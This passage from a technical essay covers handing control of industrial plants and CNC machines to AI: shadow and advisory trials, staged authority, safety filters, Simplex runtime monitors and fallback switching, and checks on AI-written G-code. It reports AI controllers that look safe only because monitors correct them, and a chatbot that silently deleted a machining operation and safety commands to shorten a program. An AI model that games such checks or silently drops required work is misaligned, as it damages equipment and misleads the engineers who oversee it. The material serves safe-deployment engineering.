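Restarting from the recorded data at every step hides even more. With the −2.2x controller, this procedure would start from the recorded errors of 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 and predict next errors of −12, −6, −3 and −1.5. These predictions shrink along with the recorded errors, so the growing oscillation never appears. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method generates no closed-loop trajectory. This is a serious limitation because water sprayed near the drum's inlet takes minutes to reach the outlet. If the controller's steps match the one-second data,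 its 15-step forecast covers only 15 seconds.

The test also applied the 10% limit differently from how it would work in service. In the full design, the controller searches past production for similar moments and stays close to what operators did then. For simplicity, the test used the operator's actual action at that same moment, but there would be no such action to use once the AI ran the drum.

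The replay shows that the controller can turn real factory data into limited recommendations. In Wu and colleagues' examples, those recommendations push temperature and moisture towards their targets. Engineers could also use such a replay to check the model by comparing its forecasts for the operators' own actions with what happened next. A live test is still needed to show whether the tobacco would be better.

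### When people carry out the advice

In advisory mode, people carry out some of the AI's proposals, which produces real responses from the plant. An ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan, like Google's data centres, went through an advisory period before the AI took control. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that advised operators at four coal-fired power stations in China. It had learned from one to two years of operating records without experimenting on the boilers. For each control variable, the screen shows the current value above the recommended one, which appears in red if the two are far apart and in yellow if the gap is moderate. The layout follows the station's own control screens, so operators can quickly find the right control and make the change. They can also type in information that no sensor supplies, such as the chemical properties of the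 coal.

In tests lasting roughly one to two hours, the largest gains in combustion efficiency ranged from 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. Zhan and colleagues estimate that a gain of half a point saves a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. In one test, the exhaust gas also cooled from 136.7 to 128.1 °C, which suggests that less heat was escaping. But each test compared the boiler with its own state at the start, so the effect of a change in the coal or the weather could be mistaken for an effect of the advice. The reported gains are also peaks, and the highest value of a fluctuating measurement over an hour will usually exceed its starting value.

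Zhan and colleagues do not report which recommendations the operators declined, which could matter a great deal. Suppose an AI makes 80 recommendations in ordinary conditions, each gaining one point, and 20 in unusual conditions, each losing six. Carrying out all 100 would lose 40 points. Operators accept the 80 good ones, reject 18 of the bad ones and miss two. The record shows 82 accepted recommendations with an average gain of 0.83 points, but that result reflects the AI and the operators together. Acting alone, the AI would also carry out the 18 bad recommendations that the operators rejected. The record can also understate how well the AI would perform alone, if operators reject good advice because it is unfamiliar.

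Giving advice only on request distorts the record further. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a training system for operators of air separation plants, which split air into its component gases. The system recommends the next set of values when the operator asks for help, and the operator enters them by hand. In a working plant, operators would tend to ask when something had gone wrong. Many disturbances fade without help, so the advice would appear to cause recoveries that would have happened anyway.

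To limit these biases, engineers can log every recommendation, including the rejected ones, with the value the operator entered, the time and the reason. They can also choose at random which shifts receive the advice, then compare all the hours with advice to all the hours without it, whether or not the operators followed it. Random assignment removes the selection bias, but the comparison still measures the combined performance of the operators and the AI. Operators who come to trust the advice may also stop checking it.

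### Why slow entry is a different test

Even if operators followed every recommendation, advice would differ from closed-loop control because people enter values slowly. *DeepThermal* works with 30 to 50 actions and learned from data at intervals of 20 to 30 seconds. If every recommended value changed that often, an operator would have to enter at least 60 values a minute.

An operator who enters recommendations slowly can hide a controller's instability. On the delayed plant from the simulation example, the rule u = −1.2x made the error grow by about 10% a step. If an operator enters the same correction only at every second step, the errors run 10, 10, −2, −2, 0.4, 0.4. Each correction takes effect before the operator calculates the next, so a controller that would oscillate on its own looks excellent. Caution can have a similar effect. An operator who carries out only a quarter of every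 −2.2x recommendation applies −0.55x, close to what the existing controller does.

Advisory mode reveals most about changes that an operator makes and then leaves alone, such as a new temperature setpoint that stays in place for hours. If engineers wait long enough, they can see where the plant settles, how long it takes and whether the change has side effects. In one test of the air separation system, a key reading kept rising after an automatic supervisor had taken over, because the process responds slowly, and conditions returned to normal only later. Engineers can also use records of accepted advice to correct the simulator, because they show actions that the old controller never took.

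A person cannot carry out advice on a machine that needs new commands thousands of times a second. On the EXL-50U tokamak, Xing and colleagues tested their AI controller in short periods of real control. In one experiment, it held the plasma close to its target for the first 100 milliseconds. Then the plasma current began to ramp down and the plasma, still under AI control, drifted away from the target and oscillated more. A shadow log of that ramp-down would have listed the AI's proposals beside the PID controller's commands, but it would have recorded only how the plasma moved under PID control.

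## How is control handed to the AI step by step?

Once the AI controls the plant, engineers can observe how the plant responds to the AI's actions, which a shadow log doesn't record. To keep mistakes small and easy to undo, they give the AI a little authority at a time and install mechanisms that can correct or overrule it. Before setting up those mechanisms, they have to calculate how far the plant can drift and still recover.

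### How authority grows

For the boiler's feed tank, a schedule might look like this:

| Step | What the AI may change | Range | Fastest change | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level setpoint | 58–62% | 1 point an hour | Day shifts, engineer present |
| 2 | Level setpoint | 55–65% | 1 point an hour | Day shifts, engineer present |
| 3 | Level setpoint | 55–65% | 1 point every 10 minutes | Day shifts, engineer present |
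| 4 | Level setpoint | 55–65% | 1 point every 10 minutes | All shifts |
| 5 | Valve opening | Within 5 points of the PID output | 1 point a minute | Day shifts, engineer present |

The AI is given control of setpoints before valves because the PID loop limits the harm it can do. A bad setpoint leaves the tank at an awkward level between 55% and 65%, whereas an AI that moves the valve freely can fill or empty the tank. Narrow ranges keep the plant close to conditions the existing controller has already handled. Slow changes let the plant settle between adjustments, so engineers can tell which change caused which response. Lademann and colleagues note that restricting the Darmstadt AI to a few fixed settings was meant to make operation steadier but limited how far the AI could optimise.

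During attended shifts, an engineer can stop the AI and find out what went wrong. At night the fallback controller may have to take over without help, so it should be tested before the AI runs overnight. Other tanks should join only after one has run well for some time. Ten tanks running the same AI share its flaws, and they may also share a supply pipe. If all ten valves open together, the pressure in the pipe falls, which a trial on a single tank would not reveal.

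Each step in the table widens only one thing, so engineers know what to reverse if performance drops. Step 5 returns to attended day shifts because success with setpoints is weak evidence that the AI will handle a valve well.

Some designs let the AI adjust the PID loop. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, describes agents that supply the three PID gains and never command an actuator. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), the agent chooses PID parameters and the settings of a chemical process's operating recipe. This structure gave acceptable control even at the start of training. Many reinforcement-learning methods add to PID control in this way instead of replacing it, according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process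 Systems Engineering* (2025). Gains need limits too, because an AI that sets them can make the loop unstable without commanding an actuator. In the shadow-mode example, the plant settled under the rule u = −kx only if k was below 2.

Giving an AI authority over setpoints can also do harm. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes an AI agent that supervised a distillation column's PID loops. All 50 runs finished without a failure, but the agent did worse than the same loops with fixed setpoints, both at the normal operating point and under every disturbance tested. In another version of the system, a gate between the agent and the plant corrected such harmful proposals.

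### Changing controllers without a jolt

Suppose the PID loop is holding the valve at 40% and the AI, on taking over, would open it to 46%. The valve jumps and disturbs the level, although neither controller is faulty. Engineers can avoid the jump by setting the new controller's memory so that its first output equals the current opening. They can also blend the two outputs:

valve opening = (1 − w) · PID output + w · AI output

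Here w rises from 0 to 1 over, say, ten minutes. After one minute the valve would be at 40.6%. The weakness of blending is that the mixture is a third controller, which needs its own test.

The return to PID control matters more, because it may happen in an emergency. While the AI runs the tank, the PID loop's integral term can keep growing, as the AI's did in shadow mode, until the loop's output would fully close the valve. Engineers usually prevent this by continually resetting the integral term so that the PID output matches the actual valve opening. PID control then starts from wherever the AI left the valve. If the valve is too far open, PID control takes longer to correct it from that starting point, and engineers have to allow for that time when they decide how early PID control must take over.

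*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes how to replace control software in a running plant. The new program receives any stored state from the old one and first runs in shadow mode. Once its output has settled, the system turns the old program off and the new one on. When several programs are replaced together, they all switch at the same moment, and the system can automatically return to the old set if any switch fails.

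The team wanted to make the people who run plants less afraid of change. They describe a line manager who refused a process improvement already proven on a pilot plant, because the last attempt to modify the PLC code had brought the whole process down. For a learning controller, though, checking that the output has settled is a weak test, since even the unstable −2.2x controller would have passed it.

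### Limits on each action

The simplest protection is to clip the AI's output. Suppose the PLC accepts only valve openings between 35% and 45% and lets the valve move by at most one percentage point a minute. If the valve is at 40% and the AI proposes 60%, the PLC moves it only to 41% in the first minute. A PLC can apply these limits without a model of the plant, and they stop absurd commands immediately.

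However, limiting the valve opening does not limit the tank level. If an opening of 42% would balance the outflow, 45% might raise the level by 0.2 points a minute. Starting from 60%, the tank would reach 80% after 100 minutes, with the AI within its limit the whole time. Clipping can also block an action the plant needs. If the boiler suddenly draws enough water to require an opening of 55%, the AI can open the valve only to 45%, and the tank drains.

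### Filters that change as little as possible

A safety filter takes the state of the plant into account. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, explain why it is not enough to check that the plant is within its limits now: from some permitted states, no action can prevent a later violation. The filter therefore tries to keep the plant inside a set of states that it never has to leave. One common version chooses the action u closest to the AI's proposal that satisfies

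b(next state) − b(current state) ≥ −α(b(current state))

The function b measures the safety margin and is zero at the edge of the safe set. The function α determines how much of the margin one step may use up. For the tank, let b be 80 minus the level in per cent, and let α be a tenth of b. With one-minute steps, the level may rise by up to 2 points a minute at 60%, 1 point at 70% and 0.2 points at 78%. If the AI's action would raise the level by 1.5 points a minute, the filter allows it at 60% but cuts the rise to 1 point at 70%.

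This calculation assumes that the valve can change the rate of rise within one minute. If the valve takes five minutes, it may respond too late when the filter orders a slow rise at 78%. The margin would then have to include the current rate of rise as well as the level. Schoellig and colleagues note that a suitable b is generally hard to construct for nonlinear systems.

A predictive safety filter does not need such a function. At every step it searches for a series of moves that starts with the AI's proposal, respects all the limits and ends in a small region where a simple controller can keep the plant safe. If such a series exists, the proposal goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes the proposal just enough to make one possible. This requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. The alternative is to calculate the largest safe set in advance on a grid, but the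 computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

These filters depend on a model of the plant, and engineers usually tighten the limits to allow for the model's errors. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (2025) applies this idea to continuous antibody production, seeking a margin that reduces violations without making the filter overly cautious. It assumes, without proof, that the filtered loop remains stable. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter learned without an explicit plant model. On benchmark tasks, this filter intervened less than the alternatives, but the paper leaves plant uncertainty and real equipment to future work.

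Some reinforcement-learning methods limit only the expected total of violations, so a tank that overflows once a year could still satisfy the limit. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as giving up strict guarantees for average ones. Average guarantees make more sense for energy costs than for petrol overflows.

### The Simplex architecture

In the Simplex architecture, the AI's actions reach the plant unaltered until a runtime monitor switches control to a fallback controller. Sha and colleagues developed it for upgrading systems while they run. At demonstrations, they invited the audience to insert bugs into the software balancing a pendulum, and they report that the bugs could not degrade the control. Seto, Krogh and colleagues demonstrated the method on an industrial process that deposits thin films from a plasma (*The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades*,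 1998).

This arrangement suits AI because engineers only have to verify the monitor and the fallback, without proving anything about the neural network. The fallback can be much simpler than the AI. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the two need not offer equivalent functions. On the tank, the fallback has to keep the level within limits but does not have to save energy.

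The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still rescue the plant. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, state this condition formally. Let s be the plant's state, f(s, a) the next state after action a, β(s) the fallback's action and U the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states for which

- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R
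- no state in R belongs to U

The monitor must switch to the fallback whenever the AI proposes an action a for which f(s, a) lies outside R. If the fallback takes over inside R, each of its actions leads to another state in R, so the plant never reaches U. For a rover whose fallback brakes at a constant rate *a_max*, R contains the states in which the braking distance, v²/(2·*a_max*), is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

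This guarantee holds only if the model f is correct or its errors have a known bound, which engineers subtract from R. The sensors must also reveal the full state. Phan and colleagues assume that they do, and warn that reconstructing missing values from past measurements is error-prone. The fallback must be able to carry out β(s), which it cannot do if a valve is stuck. Some actions, such as a wrong cut by a milling machine, have no recovery.

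### When must the tank switch?

Suppose a tank's level must stay at or below 80%, where the alarm sounds. The level can rise by at most 2 points a minute. The monitor can take up to one minute to detect that the level has crossed the switching threshold, and the fallback then reduces the rate of rise steadily to zero over five minutes. During detection, the level can rise by 2 × 1 = 2 points. While the fallback acts, the average rate is half the maximum, so the level can rise by another ½ × 2 × 5 = 5 points. The switching threshold must therefore be no higher than 80 − 7 = 73%.

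For a maximum rise r, a detection time d and a stopping time T, the rule is

latest switching level = limit − r · (d + T/2)

| Case | Rise during detection | Rise while the fallback acts | Latest switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2 points | 5 points | 73% |
| Permitted rise halved to 1 point a minute, same times | 1 point | 2.5 points | 76.5% |
| Larger pump, rise of 3 points a minute, same times | 3 points | 7.5 points | 69.5% |
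| Slower valve, fallback needs eight minutes | 2 points | 8 points | 70% |

Halving the permitted rate of rise gives the AI another 3.5 points of usable range. The gain would be larger if the fallback slowed the rise at a constant rate, as the rover's brakes do, because it would then need only two and a half minutes to stop the slower rise. The switch to the fallback could then wait until 77.75%.

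The maximum rise has to account for events the AI does not cause. If the boiler trips and stops drawing water, the level may climb by 3 points a minute whatever the AI does. A monitor set at 73% would then let the level reach 83.5%. The shutdown at 95% would still protect the tank, but the monitor would have switched too late. A gauge that reads 2 points low would also make the monitor switch too late, unless it was set to switch at a reading of 71%. If the gauge freezes at 70%, the monitor never switches unless it has a second gauge or can check the level against the flows.

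A monitor that also measures how fast the level rises could let a slow fill continue beyond 73%. This is safe only if a rate limit prevents the AI from speeding up the fill before the monitor reacts. A boiler without feedwater is also dangerous, so the tank needs a lower threshold too, and the fallback cannot shut the inlet and leave it shut.

### Switching in practice

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team built the architecture for a pendulum and a small rover. The neural network ran under Linux, which does not guarantee when a calculation will finish. The monitor and fallback ran separately on the same chip, so they could take over if the network's output came late. For the pendulum, the team calculated the set of states from which the fallback would recover. The rover's surroundings were too complex for that,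 so the monitor checked simpler limits, such as speed and distance from obstacles. In a process plant, the monitor and fallback could run on the PLC while the AI runs on a server.

Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can cause instability. If the tank's monitor switched to the fallback at 73% and back to the AI at 72.9%, control could pass back and forth every few minutes. To prevent this, engineers can set a lower return level, such as 65%, and a minimum time under the fallback. In the traditional architecture, the fallback stays in control once it takes over. Phan and colleagues return control to the AI, but only if it is well away from the switching boundary or a simulation predicts that it would not trigger another switch soon.

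The AI's freedom depends on how much of the recoverable region engineers can certify. If the tank's fallback can recover from 73% but engineers can prove it only up to 68%, the AI loses five percentage points of its range. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) widen that range by choosing among several fallback controllers during operation. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) add a monitor for uncertainty, so that a physical fault can trigger the switch even before the plant crosses a fixed boundary. In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, Mehmood, Bak and colleagues (2021) rely on checks during operation instead of requiring the fallback to be verified in advance.

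### Handing over state by state

The AI can also be given control only where it is expected to outperform the existing controller. Gassert and Althoff tested two ways to decide when their learning agent should take over. In one, the agent outputs an extra number, and its action is carried out if that number exceeds a threshold. In the other, the program predicts the total future reward for the agent's action and for the existing controller's action, then carries out the one with the higher prediction.

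The test was a simulated journey across a square, usually with an obstacle in the way. The existing controller headed straight for the goal, which is the best route if nothing blocks it, but it got stuck behind obstacles. The agent could not reliably learn the task alone. Together they did clearly better than the existing controller alone, even though that controller still chose the action in more than 90% of steps. The agent took over mostly behind the obstacle, where the existing controller failed. In a plant, an AI might similarly handle only changes of feedstock and leave steady running to PID control.

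This method does not guarantee safety. It decides whether to give the agent control using the agent's own estimates of reward, which are least reliable in states the agent has seldom visited. If the agent overestimates the reward of a bad action, it gets control and takes that action. This was harmless in the simulation, because an agent that hit the obstacle stayed where it was. Gassert and Althoff write that the method can readily be deployed on a wide variety of systems, but one simulated task is weak evidence for that. On a real tank, the agent's action should have to pass the recoverability check as well as have a higher estimated reward.

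The method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) also decides action by action, but it uses predicted safety instead of reward. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) approves or rejects the whole controller, and leaves the plant to PID or model-predictive control if the evidence is unclear. Jang, Baek and colleagues tested this statistical stage gate only in simulation, on a papermaking process and a standard chemical-plant benchmark. Of the controllers it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, rising to 19.4% when operating conditions differed by 30% from those specified. Approving a whole controller is easier to audit, but it gives up the main advantage of Gassert and Althoff's method, which can use an AI that is good at only one part of the job.

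### When authority should shrink

An AI should lose authority when the reasons for granting it no longer hold. The clearest case is when the fallback is missing. If a technician takes the PID loop out of service, the recoverable region no longer exists, and the AI has to stop even if it is working perfectly. It also has to stop if the monitor loses its gauge. Other signs are gradual, such as more frequent interventions by the monitor, measurements outside the training range, or growing errors in the plant model's forecasts. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from CISA and ASD's ACSC, lists the drift of process models over time among the risks of AI in industrial plants.

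Some reductions in the AI's authority can be automatic. In Huriot and colleagues' method, the filter compares its safety predictions with what happens and uses the errors to adjust its switching criteria. In simulations, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions, but the guarantee is soft, so violations remain possible. For the tank, the PLC could return the AI from step 4 of the schedule to step 1 after two interventions in a week. It is sensible to let software reduce authority but require a person's approval to restore it, because the drift that made the AI worse may also have caused errors in the software that evaluates it.

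Sha and colleagues suggest that engineers can relax some safeguards as the risk of a new component falls, but this calls for caution with a learning controller. Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum in two ways. In one, a monitor replaced every unrecoverable action with the fallback's action, and the AI learned from the replacement. In the other, the AI received a penalty for the unrecoverable action itself. In tests from 1,000 random starting positions, the controllers that had learned from the replacements proposed unrecoverable actions in every run, while those that had received penalties never did. A controller may therefore have a clean record only because a monitor corrects its actions, so engineers should count these corrections before they loosen the monitor.

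### What to repeat after a change

A reasonable rule is to return to the earliest stage whose evidence the change has undermined.

| Change | What engineers repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained AI, same plant | Simulation, shadow mode and limited control, plus advisory mode if operators will use its advice |
| New pump or valve | Simulator checks, the switching calculation and fallback tests, then shadow mode and limited control |
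| New sensor | Tests of the monitor with faulty readings, then shadow mode |
| Retuned fallback | The switching calculation and a trial handover |
| New computer or network | Hardware-in-the-loop tests of delays and handover |
| New product or raw material | Simulation and shadow mode for the new conditions, then limited control |

An unchanged AI may need fresh approval when the plant changes. In the tank example, a larger pump lowers the highest safe switching level from 73% to 69.5%, so a monitor that still switches at 73% acts too late. A retrained AI on an unchanged plant can often pass through the stages faster, because the monitor, the fallback and the switching level are still valid.

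Phan and colleagues go much further and retrain the AI while the plant is running. After the fallback takes over, the AI continues in shadow mode and learns from simulated results of the actions it would have taken. It can regain control as soon as the return condition holds, without new trials. They argue that this is safe because the safety guarantee does not depend on the AI. Their argument holds for the unsafe states that engineers defined in advance, as long as the model and the fallback are sound. But the guarantee does not cover poor product quality, wasted energy or early valve wear, so operators who care about these still have to test the retrained AI before returning control to it.

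## How are CNC machines tested when a wrong cut cannot be undone?

Machinists cannot put metal back on a part that a milling cutter has made too thin, so they test a new program in steps to find most mistakes before the tool touches expensive material. The same steps apply when an AI has written or edited the program.

### From G-code to motion

Most CNC machines read programs in G-code, a language of short commands and coordinates. These lines cut a straight groove 2 mm deep across a part 100 mm long:

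| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `T1 M6` | Loads tool 1 |
| `G90 G54 G0 X-10 Y20` | Moves at full speed to a point beside the part |
| `S8000 M3` | Turns the spindle at 8,000 revolutions a minute |
| `G43 H1 Z5` | Allows for the tool's length and lowers its tip to 5 mm above the part |
| `G1 Z-2 F300` | Lowers the tip to 2 mm below the surface at 300 mm a minute |
| `G1 X110 F1200` | Cuts the groove at 1,200 mm a minute |
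| `G91 G28 Z0` | Raises the tool to a safe position |

The controller turns each line into a stream of setpoints for the axes, and the position loops follow them accurately even when the path is wrong. Two stored offsets link the program to the real machine. G54 holds the position of the part, and H1 holds the length of the tool. If H1 contains 100 mm but the tool is 120 mm long, the tip is 20 mm lower than the controller calculates. After the fourth line, the tip is 15 mm below the top surface instead of 5 mm above it, but still beside the part. The sixth line then drives the cutter into the metal at a depth of 22 mm instead of 2 mm.

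A wrong speed or feed can break the tool on a correct path. What matters is how much metal each tooth takes:

feed per tooth = feed rate / (spindle speed × number of teeth)

When a three-tooth cutter makes the groove at 8,000 rpm and a feed rate of 1,200 mm per minute, each tooth cuts 1,200 / (8,000 × 3) = 0.05 mm. If the program set the spindle speed to S800 instead of S8000, each tooth would have to cut 0.5 mm, and the cutter would probably snap. A programmed path can also run through a clamp, which may damage the spindle as well as the tool.

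The worst errors throw something out of the machine. ISO's *Machine tools safety* (2025), the draft of a new standard, ISO 23125-1, lists ejected tools, chuck jaws and workpieces among the main hazards of lathes, which spin the workpiece. A program that doubles the spinning speed quadruples the force pulling the jaws outwards. Under the draft, the highest permitted working speed depends on how the workpiece is clamped and on its size, mass and balance, none of which an AI can read from the G-code.

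### What can be undone?

An action is reversible if later actions can return the plant to its earlier state within a stated time and at an acceptable cost. Reversing an action is different from restoring a setting or undoing damage. Suppose a tank's level is steady at 60% with the valve 42% open, and an AI opens the valve to 45% for ten minutes, raising the level to 62%. Returning the valve to 42% restores the setting, but the level stays at 62% until the valve closes below 42% for a while. If the tank has overflowed, restoring the level does not clean up the spill.

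An operator can correct a wrong offset on a mill in seconds and move the axes back to where they started. Neither step repairs a groove that is half a millimetre too deep. Welding can sometimes fill the groove, but the repaired part has different properties.

A chemical reaction that gives off heat may be reversible only up to a point. Suppose a reactor releases 100 kW of heat at 80 °C, and the release doubles with every 10 °C rise. A cooling jacket at 70 °C removes 10 kW for each degree that the reactor is hotter than the jacket.

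| Reactor temperature | Heat released | Heat removed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 100 kW | 100 kW | Stays at 80 °C |
| 85 °C | 141 kW | 150 kW | Cools back to 80 °C |
| 90 °C | 200 kW | 200 kW | Balanced, but any disturbance upsets it |
| 95 °C | 283 kW | 250 kW | Heats up faster and faster |

If an AI lets the jacket warm up and then returns it to 70 °C while the reactor is at 85 °C, the reactor recovers. If the reactor has already reached 95 °C, the same correction comes too late and the reaction runs away until it uses up its ingredients.

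Stopping everything would make this worse, because the cooling pump would stop too. Closing the feed valve helps only with material that has not yet entered the vessel. Machine tools have similar problems. If the spindle stops before the axes do, the axes push a stationary cutter into the metal. A vertical axis that loses power can fall unless a brake holds it.

The draft lathe standard defines several kinds of stop. "Safe torque off" cuts the energy that lets a motor turn. "Safe stop 1" brakes the motor first and then cuts the energy. "Safe stop 2" brakes the motor and then keeps the drive under active control to hold the motor's position. An AI's stop command has to trigger the right kind of stop for each axis.

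### Can an AI learn what is reversible?

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to give agents an estimate of reversibility. *Learning to Undo* (2025) defines it as the probability of returning to the same state within K steps. After each action a in state s, the program waits up to K steps and records y = 1 if the agent has returned to s, or y = 0 if it has not. It then updates the estimate Φ:

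new Φ(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Φ(s, a) + α · y

Here α is a small number that determines how fast the estimate changes. If α is 0.1 and the estimate for a bad cut starts at 1, the agent must ruin seven parts before the estimate falls below 0.5. The estimate approaches the true probability only if the agent tries the action often enough and the environment stays the same, but cutting tools wear, which changes the environment.

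Whether a cut counts as reversible depends on how the machine's state is defined. If the state includes only the positions of the axes, a gouge counts as reversible as long as the cutter returns to its starting point. If it also includes the shape of the workpiece, every cut is irreversible, even a correct one. A more useful test is whether the finished part still fits inside the remaining metal. A cut that leaves too much material passes this test because another cut can remove the excess, but a gouge deeper than the tolerance fails.

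*When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states, such as an object that has fallen off a table, and uses it to decide when to call for outside help. The agent receives labels for its past states only when someone resets the environment. Because every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, a binary search can label a record of 1,000 states with about ten questions. In machining, though, each reset requires a new blank, and someone must be able to tell when the old one became scrap.

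Cameras could help, but general-purpose models are not yet good at judging from images whether a mistake can be undone. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a vision-language model had almost no predictive ability when asked directly whether a robot's situation was recoverable. A simple classifier trained on the same model's internal image features was accurate, so the features did contain the information. However, such classifiers did not carry over to different kinds of task, and the benchmark does not yet cover fracture or permanent deformation, both of which occur when metal is cut.

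### An AI-edited program on a real mill

In *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (2026), a team in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, machined three aluminium parts with a program from conventional software. The team then had ChatGPT rewrite the program to improve the quality of the parts and shorten the cycle, and used the new program to machine three more on the same mill.

ChatGPT deleted the whole operation that milled a pocket, about 31% of the code. It also removed the G43 tool-length command and the return to a safe position. The team restored G43 before cutting, because without it the tool would have broken and ruined the part. The resulting parts had no pocket and were scrap.

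Cycle time fell by 34%, from 2 minutes 39 seconds to 1 minute 45 seconds, but 45 of the 54 seconds saved came from the missing pocket. On the work that both programs did, the saving was about 8%. Average roughness fell from 0.68 to 0.11 micrometres, both within the 3.2 that the drawing allowed. The cause of the smoother surface is unclear, since ChatGPT had raised the feed rates, which normally makes a surface rougher. To explain the missing pocket, the team suggests that ChatGPT's training favours short output and that it does not understand the geometry. A single request to one model is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

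A material-removal simulation would have revealed the missing pocket before anyone cut metal. The simulator starts with a model of the blank, subtracts the space the cutter sweeps through, and compares the result with the design. Commercial simulators detect geometric errors, but the Cluj team wanted to measure surface finish, which also depends on heat, vibration and bending.

Several other experiments stop at simulation. Šket, Potočnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining*, asked two older OpenAI models to program a 150 mm cube with five holes. In simulation, GPT-3.5's program produced a collision and an off-centre hole, while GPT-4o's made the correct part. The team then gave both models a program with three planted errors: a missing command to start the spindle, a full-speed move into the metal, and a spindle speed of 716,000 revolutions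 a minute instead of 7,160. GPT-4o found all three, while GPT-3.5 reported that the code was fine. Eniş, Soyer and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive analysis of large language model capabilities in face milling operations domain*, also used a virtual twin for verification.

*MillBill* (2026) tested newer models on 100 varied parts, again without cutting metal. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 could write and run their own geometry software before submitting G-code. In the MillBill system, a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, chose only operations, tools and cutting parameters, and conventional software calculated every movement.

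| System | Surface within 0.1 mm of the design | Gouged | Excess material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B writing its own code | 7.9% | 38.99% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.0% | 4.76% | 12.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 1.50% | 4.2% |
| MillBill's software with no language model | 97.0% | 0.77% | 2.2% |
| Full MillBill system | 97.4% | 0.54% | 2.1% |

Conventional geometry software accounts for nearly all of MillBill's result. The same small model that scored 97.4% inside the system scored 7.9% when it wrote the code itself, less than the uncut blanks scored. Those figures cover only the 82 parts for which the model produced valid code. The comparison with the two larger models is less fair, because MillBill could revise its plan after feedback from the simulator that later scored it, whereas the larger models received no feedback and had a budget of two dollars per part.

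The averages also don't show failures on individual parts. On one part, Astra's program left only 1.1% of the surface within tolerance. Even a small gouge can make a part unusable, so having 97% of the surface within tolerance does not mean that 97% of parts are good. In another example, MillBill's first plan gouged 7.5% of the surface, which would have been permanent on a real machine. The language model fixed the plan by deleting the deburring pass that caused the gouge.

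A simulator can also fail to show that a tool-length command (G43) is missing, an error the Cluj team had to correct before cutting. MillBill's simulator treats every coordinate as the position of the cutter's tip, so omitting G43 would not change the simulated shape. Catching the error requires checking the code itself or using a simulator that imitates the real controller and its tool table.

### Checking for collisions

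A collision check adds the tool holder, clamps and machine to the model. Lee (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation*, proposes to prove that a path is clear instead of only simulating it. The framework builds on *GLLM* (2025), which generates G-code from plain-language instructions. It divides the workspace into small cells, each occupied by the tool, the blank, an obstacle or nothing. The cells a movement needs are

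required space = path + tool volume + safety margin

where each plus sign means widening the path by that shape. If a tool would pass 1.5 mm from a clamp and the margin is 2 mm, the proof fails. The program then sends the language model the line number and the boundaries of the overlap, and the model tries again. Full-speed moves may cross only empty cells, while cutting moves may also pass through the blank.

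That last rule limits what the proof covers. The finished part lies inside the blank, so a cut that gouges the part still satisfies the rule, as does a program that leaves out the pocket. Lee also points out that a sound path can cause a collision if someone has changed the clamps or the size of the blank. The proof applies to the set-up in the computer, so a person has to check that the set-up on the machine matches it.

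### Tests on the machine

Before production, machinists repeat the program under conditions that make an error less costly.

| Step | What it can reveal | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run without a workpiece | Paths that hit the clamps or exceed the machine's travel, and missing tools | Small depth errors and everything that depends on cutting |
| One line at a time with reduced feed | Wrong offsets, a stationary spindle, a fast move towards the metal | Forces and heat at full feed |
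| A cut in foam, wax or plastic | Missing features and wrong dimensions | Bending, chatter and slipping under real cutting forces |
| A supervised first part in the real material | Many of those force-related faults, and poor surface finish | Tool wear, warming over a long shift and differences between blanks |

Non-destructive operation means that even a faulty program leaves the part, tool and machine usable. A dry run, in which machinists often raise the program's zero point so that the tool moves through empty air, does not guarantee this. In a common set-up, leaving out G43, the command that applies the tool-length offset, puts the tip too low by the full length of the tool. Raising the zero point by 50 mm would not protect the table from a tool 100 mm long. The margin has to exceed the largest plausible error, and an AI-edited program may be missing a whole command.

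Running the program one line at a time lets the machinist compare the remaining distance on the screen with the gap between tool and part. If the screen shows 30 mm to go and the gap is 10 mm, the machinist stops. Under the draft lathe standard, position checks of this kind belong in the machine's setting mode, with the tool or a probe touching the workpiece in single steps. An AI could help by checking the program and the screen together. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) tested this with a vision-language model and screenshots from a lathe. The model was better at detecting screen errors and mismatches with the code when the prompt included a few worked examples. The team intends the method for training people who write programs by hand.

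A cut in plastic confirms the shape but reveals little about bending. For a cutter treated as a plain rod held at one end, the deflection is

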